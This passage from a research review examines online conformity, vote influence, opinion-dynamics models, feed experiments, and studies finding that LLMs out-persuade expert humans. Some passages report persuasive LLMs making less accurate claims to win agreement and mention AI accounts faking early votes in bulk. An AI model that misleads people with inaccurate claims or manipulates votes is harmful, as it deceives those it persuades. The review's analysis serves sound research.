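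A program may accurately predict which replies change minds without explaining why they do. Length helped to identify the more persuasive reply in Tan and colleagues' pairs, but padding a reply would probably not make it more persuasive. A forest that combines eight LLM scores may also use length without anyone noticing, since longer replies could receive higher scores for attention and influence. Hoang and colleagues could check this by giving the forest the length of each reply and measuring how much the eight scores improve its predictions beyond length alone.

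Theories are most useful when they predict something that a general measure of quality would not, such as how the same reply will affect posters differently depending on how committed they are to their view or how much they personally have at stake. To test such predictions, researchers need information about the poster as well as the reply, and they could collect it by giving posters a short questionnaire before the discussion.

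## Does a majority sway people online as it did in the conformity experiments?

Readers of a forum can see the arguments, how many people are on each side and how many votes each comment has. On CMV, posters with more challengers gave deltas more often, though more people supporting the same argument did not seem to help. A majority might change how someone votes, what they say in public or what they believe. Any of these can change without the others, and most research on online conformity has measured votes and public statements.

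### Asch's line experiments

In 1951 Solomon Asch had male college students look at a line on a card and say aloud which of three other lines was the same length. Each group of about eight contained only one real participant. The others were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the participant's turn.

People who judged the lines without this pressure were wrong less than 1% of the time. Participants facing a unanimous group were wrong on about a third of the 12 trials on average. Roughly a quarter of the participants never went along with the group, and about one in eight did so nearly every time. Most of the answers were correct, and 95% of participants defied the group at least once, although textbooks often present the experiment as proof that groups overpower individuals.

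Asch also varied the size of the majority. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), participants were wrong 2.8% of the time against one opponent, 12.8% against two and 33.3% against three, and larger majorities had no further effect. A single ally who gave the right answer reduced errors from about 32% to 5.5%, according to the review of human research in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026).

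In interviews afterwards, some participants who had gone along with the group said they had known the right answer but didn't want to seem out of step. Others had decided they must be misjudging the lines, since everyone else agreed. A few seemed unaware that the group had been wrong. Asch's error rates measure public statements, and only the interviews give any idea of what participants believed.

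Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, pooled 133 Asch-type experiments from 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. If people conform less in a new online experiment than they did in Asch's, this decline may therefore be the reason, rather than the experiment being online.

### Two reasons to follow a majority

In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished normative influence (going along for approval) from informational influence (treating other people's answers as evidence).

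Following a majority for the second reason can be sensible. Suppose a woman is 80% sure of her answer to a yes-or-no question, and other people are right three times out of four. If three of them independently disagree with her, her confidence should fall to 13% by Bayes' rule, and if seven do, to 0.2%. But if two of the three just copied the first, her confidence should fall only to 57%. Each additional independent answer should lower her confidence further, whereas in Asch's experiment the effect levelled off at a majority of three. His participants may have suspected that the others were copying one another, or they may have conformed because standing alone was uncomfortable.

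Anonymity and distance should weaken normative influence, because nobody can identify or punish a dissenter they will never meet. They should have less effect on informational influence, because an anonymous majority can still be right. Asch found that participants conformed less when they wrote their answers while the others gave theirs aloud. Deutsch and Gerard also found less conformity, though still some, when people answered anonymously from behind partitions.

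### How anonymity could strengthen conformity

A rival theory, the social identity model of deindividuation effects (SIDE), predicts that anonymity sometimes makes people conform more. Deindividuation is the older idea that people in a crowd lose their sense of being individuals, and with it their self-restraint. According to SIDE, they may instead switch to an identity they share with the group. Anonymity hides the faces, ages and accents that mark people out as individuals. People who already think of themselves as, say, supporters of a party will then see one another mainly as fellow supporters, and follow the group's norms more closely than they would in person. For people who think of themselves as individuals, anonymity makes the group easier to ignore.

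In 1990, Russell Spears, Martin Lea and Stephen Lee had students discuss political questions by computer. Some sat in the same room and others in separate rooms, and the experimenters emphasised either their membership of a group or their individuality. Among students in separate rooms, those reminded of the group moved towards its norm the most, and those reminded of their individuality moved towards it the least.

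*LLMs Trust Their Own* describes another experiment, a 1990 version of Asch's, in which participants publicly conformed 58% of the time when the majority belonged to their own group and 8% when it belonged to a different group. This supports the idea that group membership matters, but it doesn't show that anonymity strengthens the effect. Goglia and colleagues note that recent research has contradicted SIDE's prediction of stronger conformity online.

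### Asch's method over a computer

In 2007 Marco Cinnirella and Ben Green found less conformity on the line task when people did it by computer than in person. *Impact of contextual and personal determinants on online social conformity* (Wijenayake, van Berkel and colleagues, 2020) describes an online quiz with questions of fact and opinion. People answered, saw a made-up chart of other people's answers, and could then change their own. About 78% switched to the majority's answer at least once. They did so more often on factual questions, when they were unsure, and when the majority was large, as one would expect if they were treating the chart as evidence. They had no group present to please, so a changed answer here is better evidence of a changed belief than a conforming answer spoken aloud in Asch's experiment. Some may still have done what they thought the researchers wanted.

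Other researchers have recreated Asch's experiment on video calls, using moral dilemmas instead of line lengths. In an experiment described by PsyPost (2024), participants moved towards the majority's unanimous but immoral answer on half of the dilemmas designed to test conformity.

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, added a check on what people privately thought. Participants joined a call with six other people, all secretly working for the researchers. They answered 18 dilemmas aloud, and after speaking they also entered an answer on an individual form. On 12 of the dilemmas, the six gave an answer that most people would reject. Participants' spoken answers differed from their answers on the form 56% of the time. When the group's answers came from a recorded voice that participants took for an AI system, the figure was under 3%. One participant asked,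 "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

Physical distance evidently doesn't remove normative pressure when people can see and hear one another. The experiment is less informative about belief, because nobody asked the participants for their views before the call, and the paper doesn't make clear whether its main measure of conformity uses the spoken or the written answers. The group may have influenced the written answers as well.

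### Early votes and later votes

Voting on a comment is quicker than replying, and voters on most forums don't have to give their names or reasons. If highly rated comments attract more upvotes, the early votes may have influenced later voters, or the comments may be good. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) separated these explanations with a randomised experiment on a news discussion site similar to Reddit. Over five months, the researchers randomly assigned 101,281 comments to start with an extra upvote, an extra downvote or neither.

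The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote a comment that started with an extra upvote. For example, if 5% of readers would normally upvote a comment, 6.6% would do so after the extra upvote. Comments with the extra upvote finished with scores 25% higher on average. An extra downvote attracted more downvotes, but it also attracted upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. MIT News reports that upvotes led to more upvotes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on economics, IT, general news or "fun".

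An extra upvote might raise a comment's score just by attracting people who tend to upvote. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the researchers could check this because they observed the same users repeatedly. They found little sign that the extra votes attracted different kinds of voters, but similar voters gave a larger share of upvotes. Taylor calls this opinion change, but a change in how people rated a comment doesn't show that anyone came to believe what it said.

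*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports similar experiments on 93,019 Reddit posts and 96,486 Reddit comments. The table compares the effects on average final scores.

| | Extra upvote | Extra downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, Muchnik and colleagues | +25% | No lasting effect |
| Comments, Glenski and Weninger | No clear increase | −37% |
| Posts, Glenski and Weninger | +11% | −5% |

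The results for comments are almost opposite. One reason may be that Reddit ranks comments by votes and shows only the top 200 by default, while the site in the earlier experiment listed them by time. A comment that loses a vote on Reddit may sink to where few people see it, so its low final score would reflect a lack of readers rather than a lack of approval. A few enormous scores also have a large effect on Reddit's averages. Whatever their exact effect, early votes are easy to fake, and AI accounts could supply them in bulk.

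Whether early ratings matter in the long run depends partly on who is open to influence. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, model a site where each person sees the average rating so far and then gives a rating between 0 and 1:

rating given = λ × average so far + (1 − λ) × own opinion

The number λ is the weight the person gives to the average. If λ is unrelated to people's own opinions, the average eventually settles at the mean of those opinions, however misleading the first ratings were. Now suppose half of the readers think a comment deserves 1 and the other half think it deserves 0. If its admirers ignore the average and its critics give it a weight of 0.8, the average settles at 0.83 instead of 0.5, whatever the first ratings were. It settles higher because the critics are easier to sway.

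The first ratings have a permanent effect only if people give more weight to the average when it is further from their own opinion. If they give it less weight when it is further away, as in bounded confidence, those who disagree pull the average back. (One figure caption in the paper reverses this, contradicting the paper's own theorem.) A Reddit score is a total, not an average, so the model doesn't apply to it directly.

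### Verdicts on everyday dilemmas

Goglia and colleagues looked for conformity in what people write on the Reddit forum AmItheAsshole. Someone describes a conflict, and commenters can give one of four judgements: the poster is at fault, the poster is not at fault, everyone is at fault, or nobody is. Readers upvote the comments they agree with. After 18 hours, the forum adds up the votes for each judgement and displays the winner near the post's title.

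Goglia and colleagues used 6,366 popular threads that Goglia and Vega (2024) had collected in *Structure and dynamics of growing networks of Reddit threads*. They kept the 4,695 threads with at least 50 comments after the verdict, which had about four million comments in total. In a sample of 800 threads, the mix of judgements was stable in the last 100 comments before the verdict and changed in the first 50 comments after it.

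To see whether people moved towards the majority, the researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 if everyone in a thread gives the same judgement and 1 if the four judgements are equally common. Entropy did not fall noticeably after the verdict, which they take as evidence against collective conformity. However, they calculated it from all the judgements in the thread so far, so later ones could hardly change it. For example, if 1,000 people have split 80% to 20% between two judgements, the entropy is 0.36. If the next 100 all side with the majority, it falls only to 0.34.

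A second analysis tested for a sudden jump at 18 hours in the percentage of comments that matched the verdict. The table gives the change. The published results seem to swap the labels of the second and fourth verdicts, since they assign most of the comments to the rarer one, and the table corrects this.

| Verdict | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The author is at fault | +1.26 |
| The author is not at fault | +0.75 |
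| Everyone is at fault | −0.42 |
| Nobody is at fault | +0.51 |

Three of the four changes are towards the majority, and all four are small. Goglia and colleagues still describe their results as anti-conformity, though not as a collective trend. They base this partly on the next 12 hours, when judgements matching the last two verdicts became rarer more quickly than before.

Over the longer term, more comments gave no judgement. The researchers suggest that the verdict makes people less interested in judging. This may be because judgements no longer count once the forum has announced the result, so people who stop giving them aren't necessarily resisting the majority.

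Readers may also have learned little from the verdict, because popular comments usually show which judgement is ahead well before 18 hours have passed. Some people may already have conformed by then. Only 1% of users gave another judgement after the verdict, so the study, which measures public statements, can't show that anyone changed their statement or their belief. Goglia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the verdict to be the cause.

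The study found no link between the verdict and language expressing a shared identity. The social identity model of deindividuation effects (SIDE) would not predict strong conformity among commenters who don't see themselves as a group, but the study did not measure whether these commenters do.

Asch's participants also had to answer every time, while a forum user who disagrees with the majority can leave. Goglia and Vega found that people on AmItheAsshole mostly interact with one other user, often in a single message. If users who disagree with the majority are more likely to say nothing, the majority will look larger than it is, even if nobody has changed their mind.

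## Do positions on social media move as the models say?

Votes and verdicts show how people respond to a majority on one question, while the population models predict how each person's opinion will change over time. In these models, averaging brings positions together, bounded confidence gathers them into separate camps, and repulsion pushes the camps apart. Platforms keep years of records on the same accounts, so researchers can look for these patterns if they can infer an account's position from what it reposts, follows or writes.

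### How D-MODD works

Achitouv, Chavalarias and Fournier-S'niehotta (2026), in *D-MODD*, tried to derive the rule of movement from data instead of assuming one. They used 57 million tweets about climate change from 2022, in English and French, of which 32.1 million were retweets (reposts of someone else's tweet). Their method has four steps:

1. They linked two accounts if one had retweeted the other more than once within three weeks. They then moved the three-week window on by seven days and repeated this, which gave them 50 networks covering 691,993 accounts.
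2. A program turned each network into a map that puts accounts with similar connections close together. The researchers trained it on two groups of "anchor" accounts that they already knew to be pro-climate or denialist.
3. They adjusted each map so that the centre of the pro-climate anchors was always at +2 and the centre of the denialist anchors always at −2.
4. For every position on this scale, they took the accounts there and calculated how far each had moved by the next map.

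The average movement at a position x is the drift, and the variation around that average gives the diffusion:

drift at x = average change in position ÷ time between maps

diffusion at x = variance of the change ÷ (2 × time between maps)

The model treats an account like a speck of dust in water, which a current carries along while molecules knock it about at random:

dx = F(x) dt + √(2D(x)) dW

Here dx is the change in position over a short time dt, F(x) is the pull at position x, D(x) is the diffusion, and dW is a random push with an average of zero and a variance of dt. Suppose the pull at +1 is 0.2 per week and the diffusion is 0.02. After a week, accounts that started at +1 will average about +1.2, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.02), or 0.2.

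The measured drift was about zero near −2, 0 and +2. Accounts a little to either side of −2 or +2 tended to move back, so these two positions are stable. Accounts a little to either side of 0 tended to move further from it, so that position is unstable. The random spread was smallest near −2 and +2.

Simulated accounts that followed the equation moved between positions with nearly the same probabilities as the real ones. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had estimated the drift and diffusion from those same movements. Their formula for the pull also takes the camps as given:

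F(x) = |A(x)| × (x* − x)

A(x) is the measured drift, and x* is +2 for pro-climate accounts and −2 for denialist ones, so the pull is always towards the centre of the account's own camp.

### Movement without a change of mind

Achitouv and colleagues checked whether their map puts accounts on the right side by comparing it with an LLM's reading of original tweets by 576 users whose position was clear. The two agreed 96% of the time. But a method that identifies sides well may still measure small weekly movements poorly.

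Reposts can change an account's measured position without any change in its owner's beliefs. Half of the 30 most variable accounts belonged to organisations or professionals, including six NGOs, two United Nations bodies and three journalists. The researchers suggest that both sides share these accounts' posts. If climate sceptics retweet a UN account for a few weeks, its measured position will shift even though the UN has not changed its views. Denialist accounts varied less over the year than pro-climate ones (a standard deviation of 0.89 against 1.21). The researchers interpret this as more stable opinion, but part of the difference could also be due to who shared the accounts' posts.

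If both camps became more worried about the climate during 2022, the map would not show it, because the researchers re-anchored the two centres at +2 and −2 every week. Training the program to separate two groups may also have made the gap between them look emptier than it was.

Measurement error alone can make accounts seem to be pulled back to their camp. Suppose half of all accounts stay at +2 and the other half at −2. Each reading is equally likely to be 1.5 too low, exactly right or 1.5 too high, independently of other readings. An account's second reading will then equal its true position on average, whatever its first reading was.

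| First reading | True position | Average second reading | Apparent movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3.5 | +2 | +2 | −1.5 |
| +2 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| +0.5 | +2 | +2 | +1.5 |
| −0.5 | −2 | −2 | −1.5 |
| −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| −3.5 | −2 | −2 | +1.5 |

Someone who had only the readings would see two stable camps and an unstable middle, even though nobody had moved. If some errors were large enough to push an account's reading past 0, readings near the middle would come from both camps. Those accounts' next readings would then vary widely, which would also reproduce the larger spread in the middle.

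Overlapping windows can make this illusion look like gradual movement, because successive windows share two of their three weeks. If an account's position is the average of three weekly readings with unrelated errors, an account that belongs at +2 but appears at +3.5 will on average appear at +3 the next week, then at +2.5, then at +2. Achitouv and colleagues report similar dynamics with other window lengths and steps, including one-week windows, which need not overlap, so the overlap probably didn't create the two camps. However, the errors in the table don't depend on overlap.

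The errors in placing accounts may well be large. Among accounts with a clear position and at least 20 retweets, the standard deviation of position over the year averaged 1.08, about a quarter of the distance between the camps. Few people can have changed their views on climate change that much from week to week. To find out how much of the pull is real, the researchers could randomly split each account's retweets in half, using one half to place the account and the other to measure its movement. An error in placing the account would then no longer produce an apparent return.

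The map fixes the centres of the two camps, so it could hardly have shown them converging. Their persistence is therefore weaker evidence against simple averaging than it would normally be. D-MODD also can't distinguish bounded confidence from repulsion or from attachment to a first view, because its equation doesn't include whom each account encountered.

### Do people move towards their friends?

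Kozitsin (2021), in *Opinion Dynamics of Online Social Network Users*, studied 1,660,927 adult users of VKontakte, Russia's most popular social network, in February, July and December 2018. A program estimated their attitudes to President Putin from the bloggers and public pages they followed, from 0 for a strong opponent to 1 for a staunch supporter. Kozitsin compared each user's attitude with the average among their friends and counted changes in attitude of more than 0.05.

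He found about 147,000 such changes between February and July, 60% of them towards the friends' average, and about 84,000 between July and December, 58% of them towards it. Users further from their friends were more likely to move towards them, though the chance sometimes fell again near the ends of the scale. They were also more likely to move away. Among users who moved, the share moving towards their friends was highest at middling distances.

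This looks like averaging combined with repulsion, as in Jager and Amblard's model. Kozitsin calls it a clue to where repulsion might occur, but he also explains how the pattern could arise without any influence. Suppose a user and his friends all have real attitudes close to 0, but the program places him at 0.5. If people with extreme attitudes sometimes moderate them, he may start following a few pro-government pages. The program will then record a move from 0.5 to perhaps 0.6, away from his friends, even though his real attitude has become more moderate.

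Errors can also create apparent moves towards friends. Just over half of the users were moderates, so most people's friends averaged near the middle. If the program wrongly places a moderate at 0.9 and later corrects the error, she will seem to have moved towards her friends. Moves towards friends are less common at the shortest distances, but this can be explained without a psychological theory. A user who is only 0.01 from her friends' average and moves by more than 0.05 is about equally likely to go in either direction.

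### Do people listen only to similar views?

Bounded confidence makes two claims: that people pay attention only to views within a certain range, and that they then move towards those views. Luan, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, tested something close to the first. They used three sets of data:

- replies over 24 months in a Reddit forum on US politics, with more than 100,000 users
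- replies between Italian-speaking Twitter users who discussed vaccination in March 2021
- records of who followed whom among Twitter users concerned with contentious American subjects, such as abortion and gun control

A user's confidence range is the difference between the highest and lowest opinions among the people that user replied to or followed. Someone who replies to people with opinions of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 has a range of 0.4. The ranges were narrower than they would have been with the same number of randomly chosen contacts, by about 0.6 standard deviations in both sets of replies.

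In a stricter comparison, the random contacts came from an interval based on the width of the user's real range. By chance, half of users should have a furthest real contact who is closer to them than their furthest random contact. The share was 56% to 60% on Reddit, depending on the month, and generally above 70% in the follower networks.

People therefore engage mostly with views fairly near their own, especially when they choose whom to follow. This isn't yet evidence that influence stops at a certain distance, as the rule requires, because a mild preference for similar people would also narrow the range. Luan and colleagues found that the number of contacts didn't always fall steadily with distance, perhaps because some replies are attacks on opponents. They also acknowledge that they can't separate users' choices from the effects of the platforms' recommendation systems.

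They make no claim about the second part of the rule, but report that an earlier analysis of the same Reddit data found only limited evidence that people move towards views within their range.

### One centre instead of two

*Mapping the Winds of Stance Dynamics using Potential Landscape Models* (Steel and Ruths, 2026) uses 26.3 million posts by 4,404 politicians, influencers and other public figures in Canadian political debate, from January 2022 to June 2026. A language model labelled the posts as for, against or neutral on 11,736 subjects. A statistical model then condensed the labels into a few dimensions, without fixing two camps in advance. The first dimension ran roughly from institutional to populist and the second from left to right. Finally, a neural network learned a landscape in which the slope at each point shows which way people there usually move.

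D-MODD's landscape has two valleys with a ridge between them. Steel and Ruths found only one valley, except on Instagram, where they found two. Over the period they studied, the low point of the single valley moved in a populist and right-wing direction, from the 63rd to the 72nd percentile on the first dimension and from the 55th to the 45th on the second. Most of the posts came from X (formerly Twitter), so this shift may mainly reflect that platform.

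The two results don't necessarily conflict, because one concerns a single divisive issue and the other a range of issues, and public figures have reasons to change what they say that ordinary users don't. Steel and Ruths also criticise D-MODD for assuming, without testing, that the landscape stays the same over time, and for flattening the network into a map in a way that can create patterns that aren't in the data. Their own data showed a gradual drift and abrupt breaks in September 2024 and January 2025.

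Averaging predicts a general movement towards one centre. But if everyone were averaging, the whole group should also have drawn together. Instead, people's average distance from the centre grew by about 3% over the period, so other movements must have offset the inward pull. Some of that pull could again be measurement error. The statistical model smooths the labels over time, which should reduce this error but not eliminate it.

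For people outside the training data, the landscape's forecasts 360 days ahead had a 33% smaller error than a forecast that nobody would move. But beyond about 60 days, a simple formula that moves everyone back towards an average did better.

### Influence or selection?

Even perfect measurements of people's positions wouldn't show why those positions changed. Connected people may hold similar positions because one influences the other, because similar people seek each other out, or because the same news affects them both. Knowing whether the connection or the opinion appeared first doesn't identify the cause. Suppose Ben loses faith in a party after a scandal, starts following its critics in March and first criticises it himself in April. His new contacts appear in the record before his new opinion, so the critics seem to have persuaded him.

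In some of these studies, the measurements barely separate influence from selection. D-MODD places accounts by their links to others, so an account can move in the same way whether it changes its opinion or finds new allies. On VKontakte, a user may follow a page because a friend reposted it. The friend has passed on a source of information, but Kozitsin's measure records a change of attitude.

*Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (Di Marco, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between scale and causality. Observational studies can cover millions of people but usually can't establish causes, while experiments that can do so tend to cover fewer people or narrower settings. Randomly assigning what people see can rule out selection.

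### Showing people the other side

*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence of repulsion on a real platform. In October 2017 the researchers surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later they offered a random subset $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without revealing what it would post. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side.

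Before and after, participants answered ten policy questions, and the researchers combined the answers into a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. The table shows the estimated effects, where positive numbers mean a move in the conservative direction.

| Participants | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who received the offer | +0.12 | −0.02 |
| Those who followed the account all month | +0.19 | −0.04 |
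| Those who correctly answered some questions about its tweets | +0.31 | −0.05 |
| Those who correctly answered all the questions | +0.60 | −0.14 |

Both parties' supporters moved away from the messages, but only the Republicans' movement was statistically significant. The lower rows add little evidence that the messages caused this, even though the effect seems to grow with attention. Researchers usually estimate the effect on people who complied by dividing the overall effect by the share who complied, assuming the messages didn't affect the others. Of the 316 Republicans in the top row, 121 are in the third, and 0.12 ÷ (121/316) is about 0.31. The figure of 0.60 assumes that people who remembered only some of the tweets were unaffected, which is hard to believe. The safest figure is 0.12, or 0.11 standard deviations.

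Bail and colleagues couldn't identify why Republicans moved. The messages came from prominent people, who are more polarised than ordinary voters, and Republicans may have been reacting against elites or to seeing more politics. The experiment didn't vary how extreme the messages were, so it can't show that people moved away because the views were too far from their own, as social judgment theory predicts. Someone following Bayes' rule could also move away from a message if they distrusted its source.

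Other experiments suggest that this result is not typical. *Polarization on Social Media* found that people on the whole moved towards opposing arguments. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* reports few boomerang effects, even though the news came from one-sided sources. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts Bail's result with a two-month field experiment on Facebook, in which news from the other side reduced affective polarisation, the hostility that supporters of one party feel towards the other. That experiment used news outlets instead of opinion leaders, and people can become less hostile towards opponents without agreeing with them more.

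Repulsion therefore seems possible but uncommon, and small when it does occur.

### Showing people less of their own side

If agreement from like-minded people makes opinions more extreme, seeing less of it should moderate them. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested this with 23,377 American users around the 2020 presidential election. For three months, Facebook gave lower priority to posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups in the treatment group's feeds. The table shows the average make-up of users' feeds.

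| Source of posts | Ordinary feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposite leaning | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

The change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitude measures, including ideological extremity, hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each of them.

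This doesn't contradict the 0.11 that Bail and colleagues found among Republicans. The two experiments gave people very different amounts of political content from the other side. Users with the altered feed saw roughly 71 posts a day from sources on the other side, compared with 55 in the ordinary feed. About 7% of what a typical Facebook user saw was about politics. If the same share of the 16 extra posts was political, the altered feed added about one political post a day, whereas Bail's automated accounts supplied 24 a day.

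The result is also consistent with averaging. Suppose that like-minded posts have a position of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, opposing posts 0.2 and the rest 0.5. The average post is at 0.60 in the ordinary feed and 0.52 in the altered one. Someone who got all their opinions from Facebook would eventually move by about 0.07. If Facebook accounted for a tenth of the influences on them, they would move by 0.007. If positions have a standard deviation of 0.25 across people, that is 0.03 standard deviations, far too little to show up reliably among eight measures. The experiment is evidence against a large effect of Facebook's mix of sources within three months, but not against small effects or effects that build up over years.

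Nyhan and colleagues add that increasing like-minded posts might do more harm than reducing them does good. For ethical reasons, they didn't test an increase. Users also partly resisted the reduction, since they became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they did see.

### Changing how hostile the feed is

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. An LLM identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. The researchers' software then moved these posts up or down participants' feeds as they browsed, without removing any posts or needing help from the platform.

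According to Northeastern University, people who saw less of this material felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt about two points cooler. The doorstep conversations in Miami made voters about ten points warmer towards transgender people. The two-point change is small by comparison, but it took only ten days and participants didn't have to talk to anyone.

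The Facebook experiment ran much longer and found no change in hostility towards the other party. This may be because it changed the sources people saw but barely changed the tone, with uncivil posts falling only from 3.15% to 2.81% of the feed. The experiments also differ in platform, election and participants, so the comparison can only suggest that a post's hostility matters more than which side it comes from.

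None of the population models includes hostility. In the repulsion rule, Cara drives Ana away by holding a distant opinion, however politely she expresses it. Piccardi and colleagues selected posts for their hostility, not for their distance from the reader's views. They also measured feelings towards a party, so their result doesn't show whether opinions on policy would move the same way. An experiment could separate the effects of hostility and distance by showing people moderate and extreme versions of an opposing view, each in a friendly and a hostile tone, and measuring both their opinion of the policy and their feelings about its supporters.

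## Why are conversations with AI persuasive?

In the feed experiments, nobody answered participants' objections. An LLM can answer them within seconds, and can do this for many people at once. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, that compared LLMs with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged up to ten rounds of messages with a persuader and rated the proposal again. The persuader was randomly chosen to be a person or an LLM, and participants weren't told which. The table shows each human group's effect relative to a non-political chat, and how much larger the AI's effect was.

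| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Of the participants who at first opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the human groups.

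In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The sums were small, so AI's lead might be different for larger donations.

The conditions suited AI. Canvassers normally work face to face, but here they had to type to strangers. The software also prevented people from pasting prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply.

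The researchers tried two ways of closing the gap. First, they coached the debaters for eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, review their old conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but they gained only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

Second, the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, whereas the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, AI lost 4.2 points and tied with the coached debaters (margin of error about ±1.7 points). AI's lead therefore depended on the length or speed of its replies, but the researchers changed both at once, so the experiment doesn't show which.

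### Why earlier studies found a tie

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no real difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and people. LLMs were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

In seven of these twelve comparisons, participants read a single message, which gave AI little chance to use its speed. Five of the comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are now very old. Most of the human writers were not experts with large prizes to win. The pooled result therefore doesn't show how modern LLMs would compare with experts in a conversation.

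When Hölbling and colleagues analysed several features of the studies together, LLMs seemed to do about half a standard deviation worse with single messages than in conversations. But this analysis estimated five effects from only twelve results, and it also implied that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models. Experiments that vary the format directly are more reliable evidence.

The meta-analysis suggests that LLMs do well on the ELM's central route because their messages are analytical, while humans do better on the peripheral route, which includes emotional and personal cues. Its seven studies can't establish this because they mostly measured whether participants were persuaded, not how they processed the messages. An analytical style can also be a peripheral cue that the writer is an expert.

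### The amount of information

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* attributes AI's advantage to the amount of information it provides. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when it had no limits and about 12 when it did. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Once the researchers controlled for the number of claims, AI and human persuaders no longer differed clearly in persuasiveness.

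*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with the same lead author, had LLMs talk to 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political issues. The study randomly assigned each LLM one of eight instructions on how to persuade. Simply telling the LLM to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, and telling it to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Telling it to appeal to the other person's moral values or to use deep canvassing moved opinions less than the plain instruction did.

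Because the instruction to use facts was randomly assigned, we know it made LLMs more persuasive. The number of factual claims may not be the reason, since the instruction may also have changed the length or tone of the replies. It is still a good candidate, because persuasion generally rose when a different instruction or extra training increased the number of claims. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. At that rate, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the limited AI's persuasion by 7.5 points, but the reduction was 4.2, so later claims may add less than earlier ones.

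Larger LLMs were more persuasive, but later training could matter more than size. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that using ten times as much computing power in the initial training would add 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that they believed were the same size differed by 3.5 points.

Election experiments also suggest that facts make AI persuasive. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues had LLMs argue for one of the two leading candidates in the United States, Canada or Poland. An LLM arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and opposing voters in Canada and Poland moved around 10 points. The LLMs mainly used relevant facts and evidence, though those supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

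It is less clear how the ELM would explain the success of information. Each claim may give people another reason to agree, or a longer list of claims may be more likely to include the one that matters to them. Both would be central-route persuasion. But the length of the list could also persuade people regardless of what the claims say, which would make it a peripheral cue.

AI's lead over people was larger among participants who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). This fits either route, since people who know less find more of the claims new but are also less able to judge them. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that people who enjoy thinking were easier for LLMs to convince. The ELM predicts this if the arguments are good, though about one message in six from either side in that study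 contained a fallacy. People who trusted LLMs more were also easier to convince, which looks more like the effect of a credible source.

Researchers could separate the routes by repeating the exam experiment with an LLM. The LLM would give ten or thirty claims, all strong or all weak, to people with or without a personal stake in the issue. If the number of claims is mainly a cue, thirty weak claims should persuade people without a stake but not people with one.

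### Does the information have to be true?

In the ELM, a strong argument is one that people find convincing when they think about it, whether or not it is true. Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims with the help of an LLM and rated 81% as accurate. But the most persuasive LLMs became less accurate when instructed to use information. The share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for the newer version of GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments.

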